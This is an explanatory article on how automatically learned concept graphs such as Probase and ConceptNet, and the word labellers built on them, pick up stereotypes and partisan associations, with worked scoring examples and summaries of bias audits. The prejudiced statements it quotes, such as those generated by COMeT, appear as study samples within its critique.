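# Bias in automatically learned concept graphs and in the tools that label words as neutral or loaded

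## Concept graphs, is-a statements and loaded words

A concept graph, or word-concept taxonomy, is a network that links terms to categories. Each link is an is-a statement, such as "a cat is an animal". The member (cat) is called the instance, and the category (animal) is called the concept. Search engines, advertising systems and text classifiers use these graphs to look up what kind of thing a word refers to. Writing out millions of categories by hand would take too long, so researchers have built the largest concept graphs with software that scans web pages for sentences of a certain form and counts them. Those sentences contain stereotypes, insults and political opinions as well as facts, and the software stores them all in the same format.

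The consequences are most visible when a program uses the graph to judge words. A word labeller is a tool that marks words or phrases as neutral or loaded, or as positive, negative, toxic or non-inclusive. If a labeller flags one political camp's vocabulary more often than another's, users may suspect censorship. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases nobody made a decision about the word, and the flag comes from how people used it in the text the software learned from.

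### One word with several categories

In *Load and query the Microsoft Concept Graph in Neo4j*, the programmer jexp (2016) loaded a graph that Microsoft Research had learned from the web into a database and looked up the ten strongest concepts for a harmless word, "apple". Fruit came first with 6,315, then company with 4,353, food with 1,152 and brand with 764. Fresh fruit, fruit tree, crop, corporation, manufacturer and firm followed. Each number is how many times the software found that is-a statement. A concept's typicality for a term is its share of the term's extracted is-a statements. Among these ten concepts alone, fruit's share is about 42 per cent and company's is about 29 per cent.

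The graph has a single entry for "apple", which mixes the fruit with the company. A second word usually makes clear which one a writer means. Microsoft Research's *Conceptualization*, the page for a service built on the graph, gives the examples of "pie", which leads to the fruit senses, and "ipad", which leads to the company. jexp used a crude method to get this effect, finding the concepts that both words share and adding up the counts.

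The sums also show that the graph contains some odd statements. The total for fruit is 6,316 for "apple" and "pie" together, one more than for "apple" alone, so the graph must contain the statement "pie is a fruit" exactly once. The same subtraction gives ten extracted statements that "engineer" is a company. A link therefore means only that at least one sentence seemed to fit. In the manual for the research version of the graph, Microsoft Research's *Probase* (2016), the developers warn that a stored pair is evidence for a claim, and that the evidence may be wrong or the software may have misread it. Their example is a stray sentence containing "dogs such as cats", which is enough to put "cats are dogs" into the graph.

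The counts are not probabilities. Escalante's *Getting Started with the Microsoft Concept Graph in Neo4j* divides them by 10,000 and presents the results as the chance that an instance belongs to a concept. But the most frequent pair in the tutorial's sample of the data, age as a factor, has a count of 35,167, which would give a probability of 3.5.

### The main collections and what people made them for

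Microsoft Research started Probase, the project behind this graph, in October 2010. Its software searched for Hearst patterns, described by the computer scientist Marti Hearst in 1992, which are wordings like "animals such as cats" from which a program can extract an is-a statement. The project page, Microsoft Research's *Probase*, gives the goal as making machines "aware" of the mental world of human beings. It reports that the team derived about 2.65 million concepts and 20.8 million is-a pairs from 326 million sentences, taken from 1.68 billion web pages. By the team's count, the noun section of WordNet, the standard hand-made dictionary for software, had 25,229 concepts.

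Besides aiming for size, Wu, Li and colleagues (2012) wanted to include categories without a clear boundary, such as "large company", "best university" and "beautiful city", because people use them when they write and search. *Probase* objected that earlier taxonomies treated knowledge as black and white and tended to leave such categories out. Including them was sensible for a search engine, but it also means that the graph allows opinions by design, since somebody has to judge which university is best.

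The Probase team checked accuracy by having human judges look at up to 50 members of each of 40 concepts, and the judges found 92.8 per cent of the pairs correct. The concepts included aircraft models, companies and films, which a judge can look up. The figure is good evidence that the software extracts pairs from sentences accurately, but much weaker evidence about categories on which judges might disagree.

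The Microsoft Concept Graph, released in 2016, is the public version of this work. According to its entry in the Netzschleuder catalogue of network data, *Microsoft Concept Graph* (2020), it contains 33,377,320 relations between 5,376,526 concepts and 12,501,527 instances. About 940,000 terms are both concepts and instances. "Animal", for example, could be a concept that includes cats and an instance of "living thing". (Escalante gives 85,101,174 relations, but the import log in the same tutorial shows 33,377,320.) Ji, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Microsoft Concept Graph*, list its uses as topic search, query recommendation, reading web tables and matching advertisements, but do not mention sorting words into neutral and loaded. They count 2 million automated requests and 3,000 registered downloads since the release.

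The Concept Graph's present status is somewhat unclear. Robyn Speer, who led the development of a rival graph, ConceptNet, wrote on its blog (2018) that Microsoft had recently shut the Concept Graph down. Yet Ji and colleagues described it a year later as a working service, and the catalogue's download link leads to an archived copy of Microsoft's page from January 2022. Perhaps Microsoft closed one part and kept another. The file in circulation dates from 2016, so a word that has changed its meaning since then keeps its old categories there. Companies have continued to build such graphs for their own products. *A User-Centered Concept Mining System for Query and Document Understanding at Tencent* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes one, and *AliCG* (2021) describes another, for search at Alibaba.

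Speer's project, ConceptNet, grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a website launched by the MIT Media Lab in 1999. Anyone could type in everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as "a coat is used for keeping warm", and the site collected more than a million English statements from over 15,000 volunteers. ConceptNet turned them into a graph with many types of link besides is-a, such as "used for" and "part of", and later added material from Wiktionary, WordNet, Wikipedia's fact boxes and word games. Its purpose, according to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, is to help computers understand the meanings of words that people use. Version 5.8 came out in May 2020, when Gilbane reported more than 500,000 requests a day. Speer left Luminoso, the company that maintained the graph, in April 2021. Speer (2021) promised in a farewell post on the *ConceptNet blog* that the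 project would continue at a new address, but 5.8 appears to be the last numbered release.

ConceptNet records the provenance of each statement, meaning which sources supplied it and how many of them were independent. The sample record on the project's home page includes the user name of the volunteer who typed the statement. The Microsoft Concept Graph file has no provenance, only a concept, an instance and a count on each line, and this difference affects every later question about bias. For example, the file lists size and revenue as instances of "free rich company datum" near the top, with counts above 33,000. This looks like a stock phrase that one business directory printed on thousands of pages, but the file provides no way to check that or to rule out a slogan copied across thousands of sites.

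GenericsKB, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2020, consists of sentences instead of links. It holds about 3.5 million generics, which are general claims such as "trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere", filtered from large bodies of existing text. The institute built it to give question-answering systems general knowledge. Each sentence comes with its surrounding text and a confidence score from a trained model. Generics can count as true despite exceptions. For example, "ducks lay eggs" counts as true although male ducks lay none, and a stereotype about a nationality has the same grammar.

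WordNet is the oldest of the group. Lexicographers and psychologists at Princeton University began it in the 1980s as a dictionary arranged by meaning, with every is-a link entered by hand. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond started an independent version, Open English Wordnet, because Princeton's had hardly changed, lacked recent words and contained many errors. Their version is still updated, and its latest edition dates from 31 December 2025. Editing a dictionary by hand still involves judgement, but it leaves a record of the judgements. For example, the notes to the 2024 edition list the addition of more gendered terms and the removal of gendered language among the major changes.

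### From a graph or an embedding to a label

Many labellers use word embeddings instead of a graph. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. Software adjusts the numbers until words used in similar contexts have similar lists. "Doctor" and "nurse" have similar lists because both appear near "hospital" and "patient". An embedding has no named links, so a reader can measure how similar two words' lists are but cannot see why. ConceptNet's developers also publish embeddings that combine the two techniques. In a 2019 post about these embeddings, Speer pointed out that numbers that capture meaning from how people use words also capture those people's stereotypes.

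To use a concept graph, a labelling program looks up a word, gets back a ranked list of concepts with weights, and either passes the weights to a classifier or compares them with a threshold. *Concept-based Short Text Classification and Ranking* proposes the general form of this method, a "bag of concepts" that replaces the words of a short text with their categories. A developer could flag any term as loaded if concepts such as "insult", "slur" and "buzzword" make up more than a tenth of its extracted is-a statements. With embeddings, the developer would instead mark a few hundred words as positive or negative, train a classifier on their vectors, and use it to score every other word in the language. If "protester" mostly occurs near "riot" and "arrest", it will probably get a negative score, although the developer never looked at it.

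### Loaded words, stereotypes and partisan associations

A loaded word expresses a judgement or favours a side in addition to naming something. "Estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same levy, but "death tax" also expresses opposition to it. The two camps in the abortion debate chose the flattering names "pro-life" and "pro-choice" for themselves. A word can also be negative without being loaded. "Cancer" is very negative but doesn't favour a side, so a labeller that sorts words by pleasantness will be poor at identifying neutral words.

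A stereotype is a belief that the members of a social group share some trait, which people then apply to individuals because they belong to the group. Stereotypes can do representational harm, which is harm done by describing a group in a demeaning, distorted or stereotyped way. This harm can occur even if nobody loses a job or a loan. For example, a concept graph would do representational harm if it returned an insult as the leading category for a nationality.

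A partisan association links a term to a judgement that one political camp makes and another rejects. Examples are "a carbon tax is a job killer" and "a carbon tax is an overdue reform". A concept graph can hold both, with a count for each. Partisan associations overlap with stereotypes where politics is about groups of people, as with immigration, but the two pose different problems for the graph's editors. Few users will object to the deletion of a slur, but members of a political camp may well call it censorship when an editor deletes a partisan association, because they regard it as plain fact.

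### Four possible causes of a flag

Suppose a tool marks "protester" as negative, and users complain that its makers want to discourage protest. This is censorship-like labelling, which means labelling that looks like deliberate suppression, whether or not it is. It could have at least four causes.

The cause may be a rule that somebody wrote. ConceptNet 5.8 has such rules, though for a different purpose. Its developers excluded definitions that Wiktionary labels "offensive" or "slur", and kept a blocklist of further links to remove by hand. A dictionary can explain an insult and advise against using it, but the graph kept only the link, so someone who looked up an ordinary word could get a list of hateful synonyms. A written rule is the easiest cause to confirm if the owner publishes the file, but otherwise among the hardest.

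The label may instead come from annotators, people who rate example words or sentences so that a classifier can learn to imitate them. In that case, "protester" is not on any list. The flag reflects the annotators' own views of the examples or the instructions they followed, and strict instructions are close to a written rule.

A third possibility is that the corpus, the body of text from which a graph or model is learned, was censored. A government or platform may have removed favourable sentences about protesters before anyone collected the text, and the tool's makers may not know. Even in an uncensored corpus, the use of "protesters" may be skewed. If reporters mostly write about protesters when windows break, the word will tend to appear near negative words.

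Counts alone cannot distinguish these last two causes. Imagine that writers produce 90 hostile and 90 friendly sentences about protesters, and a censor deletes 80 of the friendly ones. The software finds 90 hostile sentences and 10 friendly ones. It would find the same numbers and build the same graph in a country without a censor where writers produced only 10 friendly sentences for every 90 hostile ones. To tell the two causes apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the graph, such as the text's provenance or a comparable uncensored corpus.

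The causes can also combine. A developer who takes counts from a skewed corpus still has to choose the score at which the tool flags a word, and that threshold is a written rule, even though it doesn't name any particular word.

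## How counting sentences turns an opinion into a category

A program can build a concept graph from web pages without understanding them. It searches for a few fixed wordings, copies the nouns on either side, counts how often each pair appears and converts the counts into scores. These steps work well for linking "cat" to "animal", but they can link a political opponent to "extremist" just as easily, because none of them depends on whether the category is a matter of fact.

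### Matching the patterns

In *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, Hearst (1992) looked for wordings that are easy to recognise, occur often in many kinds of text and "indisputably" signal that one thing is a kind of another. Microsoft Research used six of them for Probase. Applied to cats, they are "animals such as cats", "such animals as cats", "animals including cats", "animals, especially cats", "cats and other animals" and "cats or other animals".

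The patterns are indisputable evidence only of what a writer meant. Someone who writes "extremists such as land reformers" is calling land reformers extremists. The phrase has the same grammar as "animals such as cats", so the program adds one to its count for "a land reformer is an extremist", just as it would for "a cat is an animal". It also adds one when a newspaper quotes the phrase from a speech, or when a critic complains about politicians who rant about "extremists such as land reformers".

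A longer list of patterns finds more pairs but can also let in more opinion. Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018), in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, searched Wikipedia and a large news archive with a list that included "X which is called Y" and superlatives, as in "New Year is the most important holiday". Such superlatives are usually opinions. As a safeguard, they dropped every pair that only one pattern had produced, which left 431,000 distinct pairs from about 4.5 million matches. This filter is good at catching accidents of wording but less useful against a popular insult, which will eventually appear as both "extremists such as land reformers" and "land reformers and other extremists".

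### Settling which noun is the category

Many sentences have more than one noun before "such as", and the program has to choose between them. Wan, in *Tel(s)-Telle(s)-Signs*, quotes a well-known failure, "urban birds in cities such as pigeons". A program that takes the nearest noun will classify pigeons as cities. Always taking the farther noun also causes errors, because in "urban birds in cities such as Paris, Rome" the nearest noun is the right one.

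English grammar doesn't show which noun "such" refers to, but French grammar often does, because the French word for "such" agrees with its noun. It is "tels" after "oiseaux" (birds) and "telles" after "villes" (cities). Wan checked 100 French sentences by hand, and in 97 of them the nearest noun that agreed with "such" was the correct category.

The statement that pigeons are cities is a parsing error, which a better parser would remove. But the program extracted what the writer meant from "extremists such as land reformers", so a better parser would only extract that claim more reliably.

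Probase settles the choice with the pairs it has already collected. Take the sentence "animals other than dogs such as cats". The program lists the plural nouns before "such as", here animals and dogs, and compares how well each fits the members that follow. For two candidate categories y₁ and y₂ and members x₁ to xₙ, it computes the ratio

r = p(y₁) · p(x₁ | y₁) · … · p(xₙ | y₁) / [p(y₂) · p(x₁ | y₂) · … · p(xₙ | y₂)]

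Here p(y) is the share of all stored pairs that have y as their category, and p(x | y) is the share of those pairs that have x as the member. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the program chooses y₁. If a category such as "domestic animals" does not appear in the stored pairs, the program drops the adjective and uses the figures for "animals".

The program starts with no stored pairs, so it skips ambiguous sentences and returns to them later. By the second round it has found "cats are animals" far more often than "cats are dogs", so it can choose between the two readings. The second round added more pairs than any other.

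The program also has to decide how far back a list of members goes. One sentence in the Probase corpus mentions representatives in three large regions, including Europe, then in five countries, the first Australia and the last China, and ends with "and other countries". The program starts at China, the name closest to the pattern, and works backwards until the names stop looking like countries. If this works, it stops at Australia and leaves out the regions.

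When the program uses old pairs to interpret new sentences, early mistakes can lead to new ones. Microsoft Research gives the example of "non-caged animals other than dogs such as cats, wolves, fish". If "cats are dogs" has already entered the graph a few times, and "non-caged animals" is a rare phrase, the program may interpret the sentence as a list of dogs and add wolves and fish as dogs too. The developers measured accuracy on 40 test concepts. It started at 97.3 per cent and fell slightly over later rounds.

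The same process can add to the count for an opinion. Once the graph contains many extractions of "land reformers are extremists", the program will tend to count the phrase "politicians other than extremists such as land reformers" as another, even though the writer may have meant that land reformers are politicians and not extremists.

### From counts to scores

The simplest score is the extraction probability. If w(x, y) is the number of times the program extracted "x is a y", and W is the total number of extractions for all pairs, then

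p(x, y) = w(x, y) / W

Common words get an advantage from this formula. Roller and colleagues point out that a program will extract "France is a country" more often than "France is a republic" simply because "country" is the more common word. They therefore also tried a correction for frequency, called positive pointwise mutual information:

ppmi(x, y) = max(0, log [p(x, y) / (p⁻(x) · p⁺(y))])

In this formula, p⁻(x) is the share of all extractions in which x is the member, and p⁺(y) is the share in which y is the category. The fraction divides how often x and y occur together by how often they would by chance. A rare category can therefore get a high score from a few sentences.

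In the tests by Roller and colleagues, the correction didn't help on its own. On a set of pairs built around 200 mostly unambiguous nouns, the plain probability scored 0.49 for ranking true pairs above false ones, where 1 is perfect, and the corrected version scored 0.45. The score rose to 0.76 when they also compressed the table of corrected scores, so that words with similar categories received similar numbers. This smoothing also gives scores to pairs that nobody wrote. That helps categorize rare animals, but a political term can also get a score for "extremist" because similar terms have one.

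The Probase paper has two scores of its own. Plausibility is an estimate of whether a statement is true. Each sentence i that supports the statement gets a probability pᵢ of being good evidence, and the formula combines them:

P(x, y) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The statement counts as false only if every supporting sentence is bad evidence, so each further sentence raises its plausibility. pᵢ depends on things such as the pattern, the member's place in the list and the page's PageRank, which measures how prominent the page is in the network of links. The developers trained this part on WordNet, treating a pair as correct if WordNet connects the two words. They also suggest giving the New York Times more credit than a public forum. That is sensible for aircraft models, but in politics the choice of trusted sources already favours some descriptions over others.

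Typicality is the other score. A robin is a more typical bird than an ostrich, and the formula expresses this as

T(x | y) = w(x, y) · P(x, y) / Σ w(x′, y) · P(x′, y)

where the sum runs over all members x′ of the category y. A labeller needs the reverse, the typical categories of a given term, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other. The simple share of a term's extractions, which is the usual meaning of typicality, is this reverse score without the plausibility weights.

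Of all these scores, only plausibility is meant to estimate truth, and it does so by adding up agreement. Agreement is much weaker evidence about whether land reformers are extremists than about an aircraft model, because a thousand sentences may only show that many people dislike land reform. Even on settled facts, a large minority of the evidence can be wrong. Rudinger (2017) reports that KNEXT, a program that gathers general knowledge from text, found 107 pieces of evidence that the Earth revolves around the Sun and 50, almost a third of the total, that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

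### Copies and omissions

The plausibility formula is valid only if the sentences are independent. The Probase developers assumed independence because the sentences came from different web pages, written independently by different people. Copied text breaks this assumption. If each sentence has a pᵢ of 0.1, a single sentence gives a plausibility of 0.10. Twenty copies raise it to 0.88 and fifty to 0.99, although only one person wrote the original. The simpler scores have the same weakness, since each copy adds one to w(x, y). The problem especially affects political phrases, because campaigns repeat their slogans and newspapers reprint agency reports.

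Counts can mislead even when every sentence is original and true. People mostly write about what they find unusual and omit what they take for granted, a tendency called reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme objected in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that much work on extracting knowledge from text relies on the unstated assumption that people write about things as often as they happen. In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) give the example of a yellow banana, which is too ordinary to mention. They think people probably write this way because they want to be informative.

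For groups of people, the effect can be large even when no reporter lies and nothing is censored. Suppose that 95 of 100 protest marches are peaceful and get one sentence of news coverage each, while five turn violent and get 40 sentences each. Then 200 of the 295 sentences, or about 68 per cent, connect marchers with violence, although only 5 per cent of the marches were violent.

Reporting bias also affects which categories appear. Almost nobody needs to write "citizens such as protesters", so the dull category gets far fewer extractions than the dramatic one. Editors who write a graph by hand avoid this problem but have to choose the categories themselves. Kraft and Usbeck mention that political or religious views can determine whether a hand-made system classifies somebody as a terrorist or a protester. A critic can at least ask the person who made that decision for reasons.

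### Chains of is-a statements

A graph is more useful if software can combine its statements. If the graph states that Einstein is a physicist and that a physicist is a scientist, the software can conclude that Einstein is a scientist, even if it never found a sentence stating this. Many true statements are too obvious for anyone to write down. Le, Roller and colleagues give the example that a long-tailed macaque is an entity in *Inferring Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings*.

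Chaining can also fail. Liang, Zhang and colleagues show in *On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies* that Probase has strong evidence that Einstein is a scientist and that scientist is a profession, yet Einstein is not a profession. They trained a classifier to predict which chains hold, considered 12.3 million possible new links and accepted 3.86 million of them. They checked a random sample of 200 by hand and found that 92.5 per cent were correct. Their printed examples of new links involve things like supermarkets, music players and shampoo, so the figure is only weak evidence about links between people and insults.

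Suppose one page contains "extremists such as land reformers" and another contains "land reformers such as Ana Ruiz" (an invented councillor). A program that chains the two statements will conclude that Ruiz is an extremist, although nobody wrote that about her. In the same way, one hostile sentence about a group can lead the program to label every member named on other pages.

One of the most useful clues in Liang and colleagues' classifier makes this more likely. To decide whether Newton, a physicist, is also a scientist, the classifier uses the share of other physicists whom the graph already lists as scientists. This works well for physicists, but if hostile writers have called most of the well-known land reformers extremists, the classifier will count that as evidence that the next land reformer is one too. People do much the same when they apply a stereotype to an individual.

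Le and colleagues go further and enforce chaining throughout, by arranging terms in a geometric space where a member of a category always falls inside the region of every broader category. They wanted to remove contradictions such as a loop in their raw data, where an area was a spot, a spot was a commercial, a commercial was a promotion and a promotion was an area. The loop arose because "spot" and "area" each have several meanings. But enforced chaining also automatically extends a slur on a group to all of its members.

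Loops can also help to find errors. Liang et al. (2017), in *Graph-Based Wrong IsA Relation Detection in a Large-Scale Lexical Taxonomy*, used them to remove 74,000 wrong links from Probase with 91 per cent accuracy. This check will usually miss an insult like "extremists such as land reformers", because few people write the reverse, "land reformers such as extremists", and without it there may be no loop.

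### A worked example

The following example is invented, including all the numbers. A web corpus contains 100 extractions for a term, "the Harbour Plan". In 70 of them it is a policy, in 20 a controversial issue and in 10 an extremist idea. The developer of a labeller has given each category a loadedness between 0 and 1, with 0 for "policy", 0.5 for "controversial issue" and 1 for "extremist idea". The term's score is the average loadedness of its categories, weighted by typicality:

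0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20

The tool marks a term as loaded if its score is 0.5 or more, so it labels the Harbour Plan neutral. A network of websites could change the corpus by copying a single "extremist idea" sentence 100 times, or a censor could change it by deleting 60 of the "policy" sentences.

| Corpus | Policy | Controversial issue | Extremist idea | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
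| Original | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | Neutral |
| One sentence copied 100 times | 70 | 20 | 110 | 0.60 | Loaded |
| 60 "policy" sentences deleted | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | Loaded |

The scores are (10 + 110) / 200 = 0.60 after the copying and (10 + 10) / 40 = 0.50 after the deletion. In both cases, a user sees only the word "loaded" and cannot tell whether somebody spread a slogan or suppressed ordinary descriptions. The scores would not reliably distinguish the two either, because 60 copies instead of 100 would also have given 0.50.

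The raw counts can't show whether sentences were deleted either, since a skewed but uncensored corpus could also contain 10, 20 and 10. A record of each extraction's source would reveal the copying, because 101 extractions would have the same wording. Counting each distinct sentence once, a remedy that researchers have tested, would then return the score to 0.20. The remaining 40 sentences contain no similar evidence of the deletion.

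Weighting the counts by plausibility, as Probase does, makes little difference. If every sentence has a pᵢ of 0.1, the original score falls from 0.20 to 0.16, because ten sentences are fairly weak support for "extremist idea". But the score after the deletion is still 0.50. The score after copying also stays at 0.60, because the formula stops discounting a rare opinion once it has been repeated often enough.

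Correcting for frequency can change the label even when the text stays the same. Suppose the whole corpus has a million extractions, of which 50,000 have "policy" as the category, 1,000 have "controversial issue" and 100 have "extremist idea". The Harbour Plan then occurs with "policy" 14 times as often as expected by chance, with "controversial issue" 200 times and with "extremist idea" 1,000 times. If the labeller uses the logarithms of these figures as weights, the score is 0.64 and the plan is labelled loaded. The label changes because of the formula the developer chose, which is a written rule just as a threshold is.

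### Taxonomies from language models

By 2026, developers were also using language models to build taxonomies, which changes most of the steps. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) describes an Amazon system that sorts customer feedback into a tree of topics. A small language model reads every document, copies out the useful passages and adds a short description of what the customer means. Software then groups similar passages using embeddings. A more capable model identifies the distinct ideas in each group, merges those that mean the same thing, and writes topics with names and definitions. It then groups the topics under broader headings and checks each path from the top of the tree to the bottom. If the tree fails certain quality tests, the system regroups the passages and tries again.

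This removes some of the weaknesses of counting. The model can extract a category from any wording, so the result no longer depends on a few patterns. The merging step should reduce a slogan that appears 100 times to one idea, although repetition may still affect how the software groups the passages. Readers can also trace every topic to passages in the original text, whereas the Microsoft Concept Graph provides only counts.

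But a model now makes decisions that used to follow from the counts. When it merges two ideas, it must name the result. If some customers write "estate tax" and others write "death tax", the model may reasonably treat them as synonyms, and whichever name it picks will cover both. The record of passages shows what went into the topic but not why the model chose that name. The reason could be an instruction in the prompt, its training text, or the preferences of people who rated its answers during training. Much the same causes can bias a word labeller, but they are harder to see here.

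TaxCE also has the model mark each topic as positive, negative or neutral. In the Harbour Plan example, the graph supplied the categories and the developer separately assigned each one a value for how loaded it was. A critic could dispute the value for "controversial issue" and recalculate the score. In TaxCE the same model writes and rates the categories, so there is no separate table of values to dispute.

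A model may also be given only part of the text. *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds taxonomies for documents that link to each other, such as research papers with citations. The software divides the documents into clusters, about 20 for a collection of 20,000. From each cluster it selects a few documents that are close to the cluster's average and well connected to the others, and a language model names the category from those. The model then merges overlapping categories and removes any it classifies as irrelevant. This costs much less than having the model read every document. However, a dissenting paper that few others cite is unlikely to influence the name of its category, and the model could remove a small category of such papers altogether.

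There is little evidence on how often any of this happens. Mukku and colleagues tested TaxCE on product reviews, financial complaints and technical questions. They measured how distinct the topics were from each other, how much of the feedback they covered and how specific they were. On average, TaxCE beat the strongest rival method by 11.8, 20.5 and 15.7 percentage points on these measures, and three human raters gave its taxonomies 4.4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.5 for that rival. None of the three automatic measures would detect a slanted name, because a taxonomy could use one party's vocabulary throughout and still be distinct, complete and specific.

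Some studies have directly measured bias in older extraction software. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment that put names from 139 years of census data into template sentences such as "<Name> is going to school". CoreNLP, a widely used language toolkit, made more mistakes recognising female names than male ones. In another experiment, several name-recognition systems were less accurate on average for non-white names than for white ones. A person whose name the software fails to recognise may be missing from the graph, even if the text describes her. Researchers have also measured skewed descriptions in finished graphs.

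Kraft and Usbeck rely mostly on inference when they discuss newer extraction systems built on language models. Studies have found social biases in the models, so the systems are likely to have them too. Mukku and colleagues likewise warn that taxonomies from language models may inherit culturally skewed category names and underrepresent minority viewpoints. They advise companies to check for this before using a taxonomy, especially one that will help route complaints or moderate content.

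## What inspections of existing graphs have found

The most direct way to look for bias in a graph is to pick some words, usually for nationalities, religions, sexes or jobs, and count the biased entries linked to each. Several teams have done this and found many stereotypes, but the percentages they report depend heavily on how they decided which entries were biased.

### Statements about 329 words

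*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined ConceptNet and GenericsKB. The researchers took 321 words from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes in language models, and added a few missing ones such as "Armenian". The final 329 words covered origin, religion, gender and profession. More than 100,000 ConceptNet links and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences contained one of them. The researchers turned the links into sentences. For example, "American", "is a" and "citizen of America" became "American is a citizen of America".

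Two programs then marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. VADER measures sentiment with rules and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. The other program, a trained language model, measures regard, meaning how favourably a sentence presents its subject. The team hid the names of the groups first, so that a program's own prejudice against a name would not affect the result. The negative score for a word t is

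O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) / (all statements about t)

and the positive score has the same form.

By regard, 3.4 per cent of the ConceptNet statements and 38.6 per cent of the GenericsKB statements were positive or negative. By sentiment, the figures were 4.5 and 36.5 per cent. The university's news article, Gruet's *'That's Just Common Sense'* (2022), reported bias in "up to 38.6%" of the "facts" used by AI, which overstates the result. The team scored only about 30,000 of GenericsKB's roughly 3.5 million sentences, all of them about groups of people. The percentage also includes praise, such as "British people are brilliant", which the team counted as favouritism. ConceptNet, the more widely used of the two, had the much lower figure. Part of the gap may come from length, since GenericsKB's full sentences have more room for a pleasant or unpleasant word than ConceptNet's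 short links.

The highest negative regard score for any word was about 17 per cent in ConceptNet and 100 per cent in GenericsKB. Some words had thousands of statements and others almost none, and a word with only one statement can easily reach 100 per cent. "Muslim" had a high share of negative statements, and "sharia" scored poorly in both collections. Politicians, prisoners and performing artists also scored poorly, while CEOs, nurses and physicians scored well. "Psychologist" had high scores for both positive and negative regard.

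Some entries are clearly prejudiced. ConceptNet linked "lawyer" to "dishonest" and listed "brain washing" as a use of a church. GenericsKB included the claim that the Chinese are a very reclusive people.

According to Gruet, the study showed that women are seen more negatively than men, whereas Kraft and Usbeck read the same study as finding no significant difference. In ConceptNet, 94.1 per cent of statements about gender words had neutral regard, with a standard deviation between words of about 1.4 percentage points. The share of non-neutral statements was therefore similar for words for women and words for men. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the statements about one sex could still be more negative.

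### Prejudice or an unpleasant subject

A statement can score negative because it is prejudiced or merely because its subject is unpleasant. VADER would probably rate the invented sentence "firefighters risk death in burning buildings" as negative because it contains "risk" and "death", although it doesn't insult firefighters. The low score for prisoners may have a similar explanation.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested their measures by asking crowd workers to mark statements as prejudice, favouritism or neutral. Three workers rated each of 1,000 statements from ConceptNet and more than 500 from GenericsKB. In the ConceptNet sample, workers saw prejudice in 34 per cent of the statements with negative regard and 53 per cent of those with negative sentiment. Of the statements that workers considered prejudiced, 70 per cent had negative regard and 26 per cent had negative sentiment. The regard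 measure therefore flagged about twice as many statements as prejudiced as the workers did, and the sentiment measure about half as many.

The workers also disagreed with each other, and their agreement on ConceptNet was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team had reason to prefer the programs to a plain list of biased words, which did worse than either program at finding prejudice. But 3.4 per cent is at best a rough estimate of the share of these statements that are biased.

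The word "British" shows how a score can mislead. Gruet lists British people among the groups that the data disfavours, but the phrases that Mehrabi and colleagues print as the source of the negative scores include "barking mad", "blind man's buff", "accident and emergency" and "actual bodily harm". These are British English expressions, not opinions about the British. They probably came from Wiktionary, one of ConceptNet's sources, which marks words used mainly in Britain. The software turned the link between "barking mad" and "British" into a sentence that looked like an insult. The phrases for "female" similarly mix "cervical cancer" and "admonitrix", a rare word for a woman who admonishes, with real slights such as "weaker sex". The percentages combine these cases, although anyone who reads the entries can tell them apart.

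### A model trained on ConceptNet

COMeT is a language model trained on ConceptNet to suggest missing links. Mehrabi and colleagues gave it the same words with each of 34 types of link, such as "causes" and "is capable of", and collected the ten most likely answers each time. This produced about 112,000 statements, including "Muslim causes terrorism", "Mexican causes poverty" and "policeman causes death".

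| Share of statements that were not neutral | ConceptNet | COMeT |
|---|---|---|
| By regard | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| By sentiment | 5.1% | 37.4% |

The model's share was about five times as high as the graph's by regard and seven times as high by sentiment. (The regard figure for ConceptNet differs slightly from the 3.4 per cent above, probably because the team averaged it differently.) Crowd workers rated only 56 per cent of a sample of COMeT's output as neutral, but the sample covered just three types of link that tend to produce descriptions of people.

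However, the comparison probably exaggerates the amplification. Volunteers could leave an entry blank if they had nothing to say about what a nationality causes, but the researchers collected ten answers from COMeT for every combination, even when no sensible answer existed. COMeT's developers had also started from GPT, a language model already trained on other text, so some of the stereotypes may have come from that text. The experiment is good evidence that a model built on a graph can be more biased than the graph, but it doesn't show how much of the bias came from ConceptNet. The researchers later removed the non-neutral links and retrained the model, but these scores changed only slightly.

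### Accurate graphs and fair graphs

Graphs such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, mostly record facts about particular people, places and organisations. Insults are less of a problem there, but the selection of people can still be lopsided. In their survey of 18 papers on social bias in such graphs, Kraft and Usbeck distinguish factual graphs from fair ones. A graph that lists only men as presidents of the United States is factual. It is unfair for software to infer from it that a woman cannot or will not become president, and the inference is also false if the software takes it to mean that the law bars women. Kraft and Usbeck want software to draw its inferences from a description of the world as it should be.

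People can agree on that goal more easily for presidents than for disputed political questions. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment in which a researcher asked crowd workers to answer factually whether Catalonia is part of Spain, and the answers differed widely. People disagree about what is factual on such questions, so an editor who decides what the graph should contain will seem partisan to somebody. The researcher suggested asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds, so that others can trace where an answer came from.

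The survey also found that the research was narrow. All the studies treated gender as binary, and most looked at occupations. Only one compared its measure of bias in graph embeddings with census data. The others mostly accepted a measure if its results matched familiar stereotypes, so it is unclear how high a score must be to indicate more than random variation.

### Professions in graph embeddings

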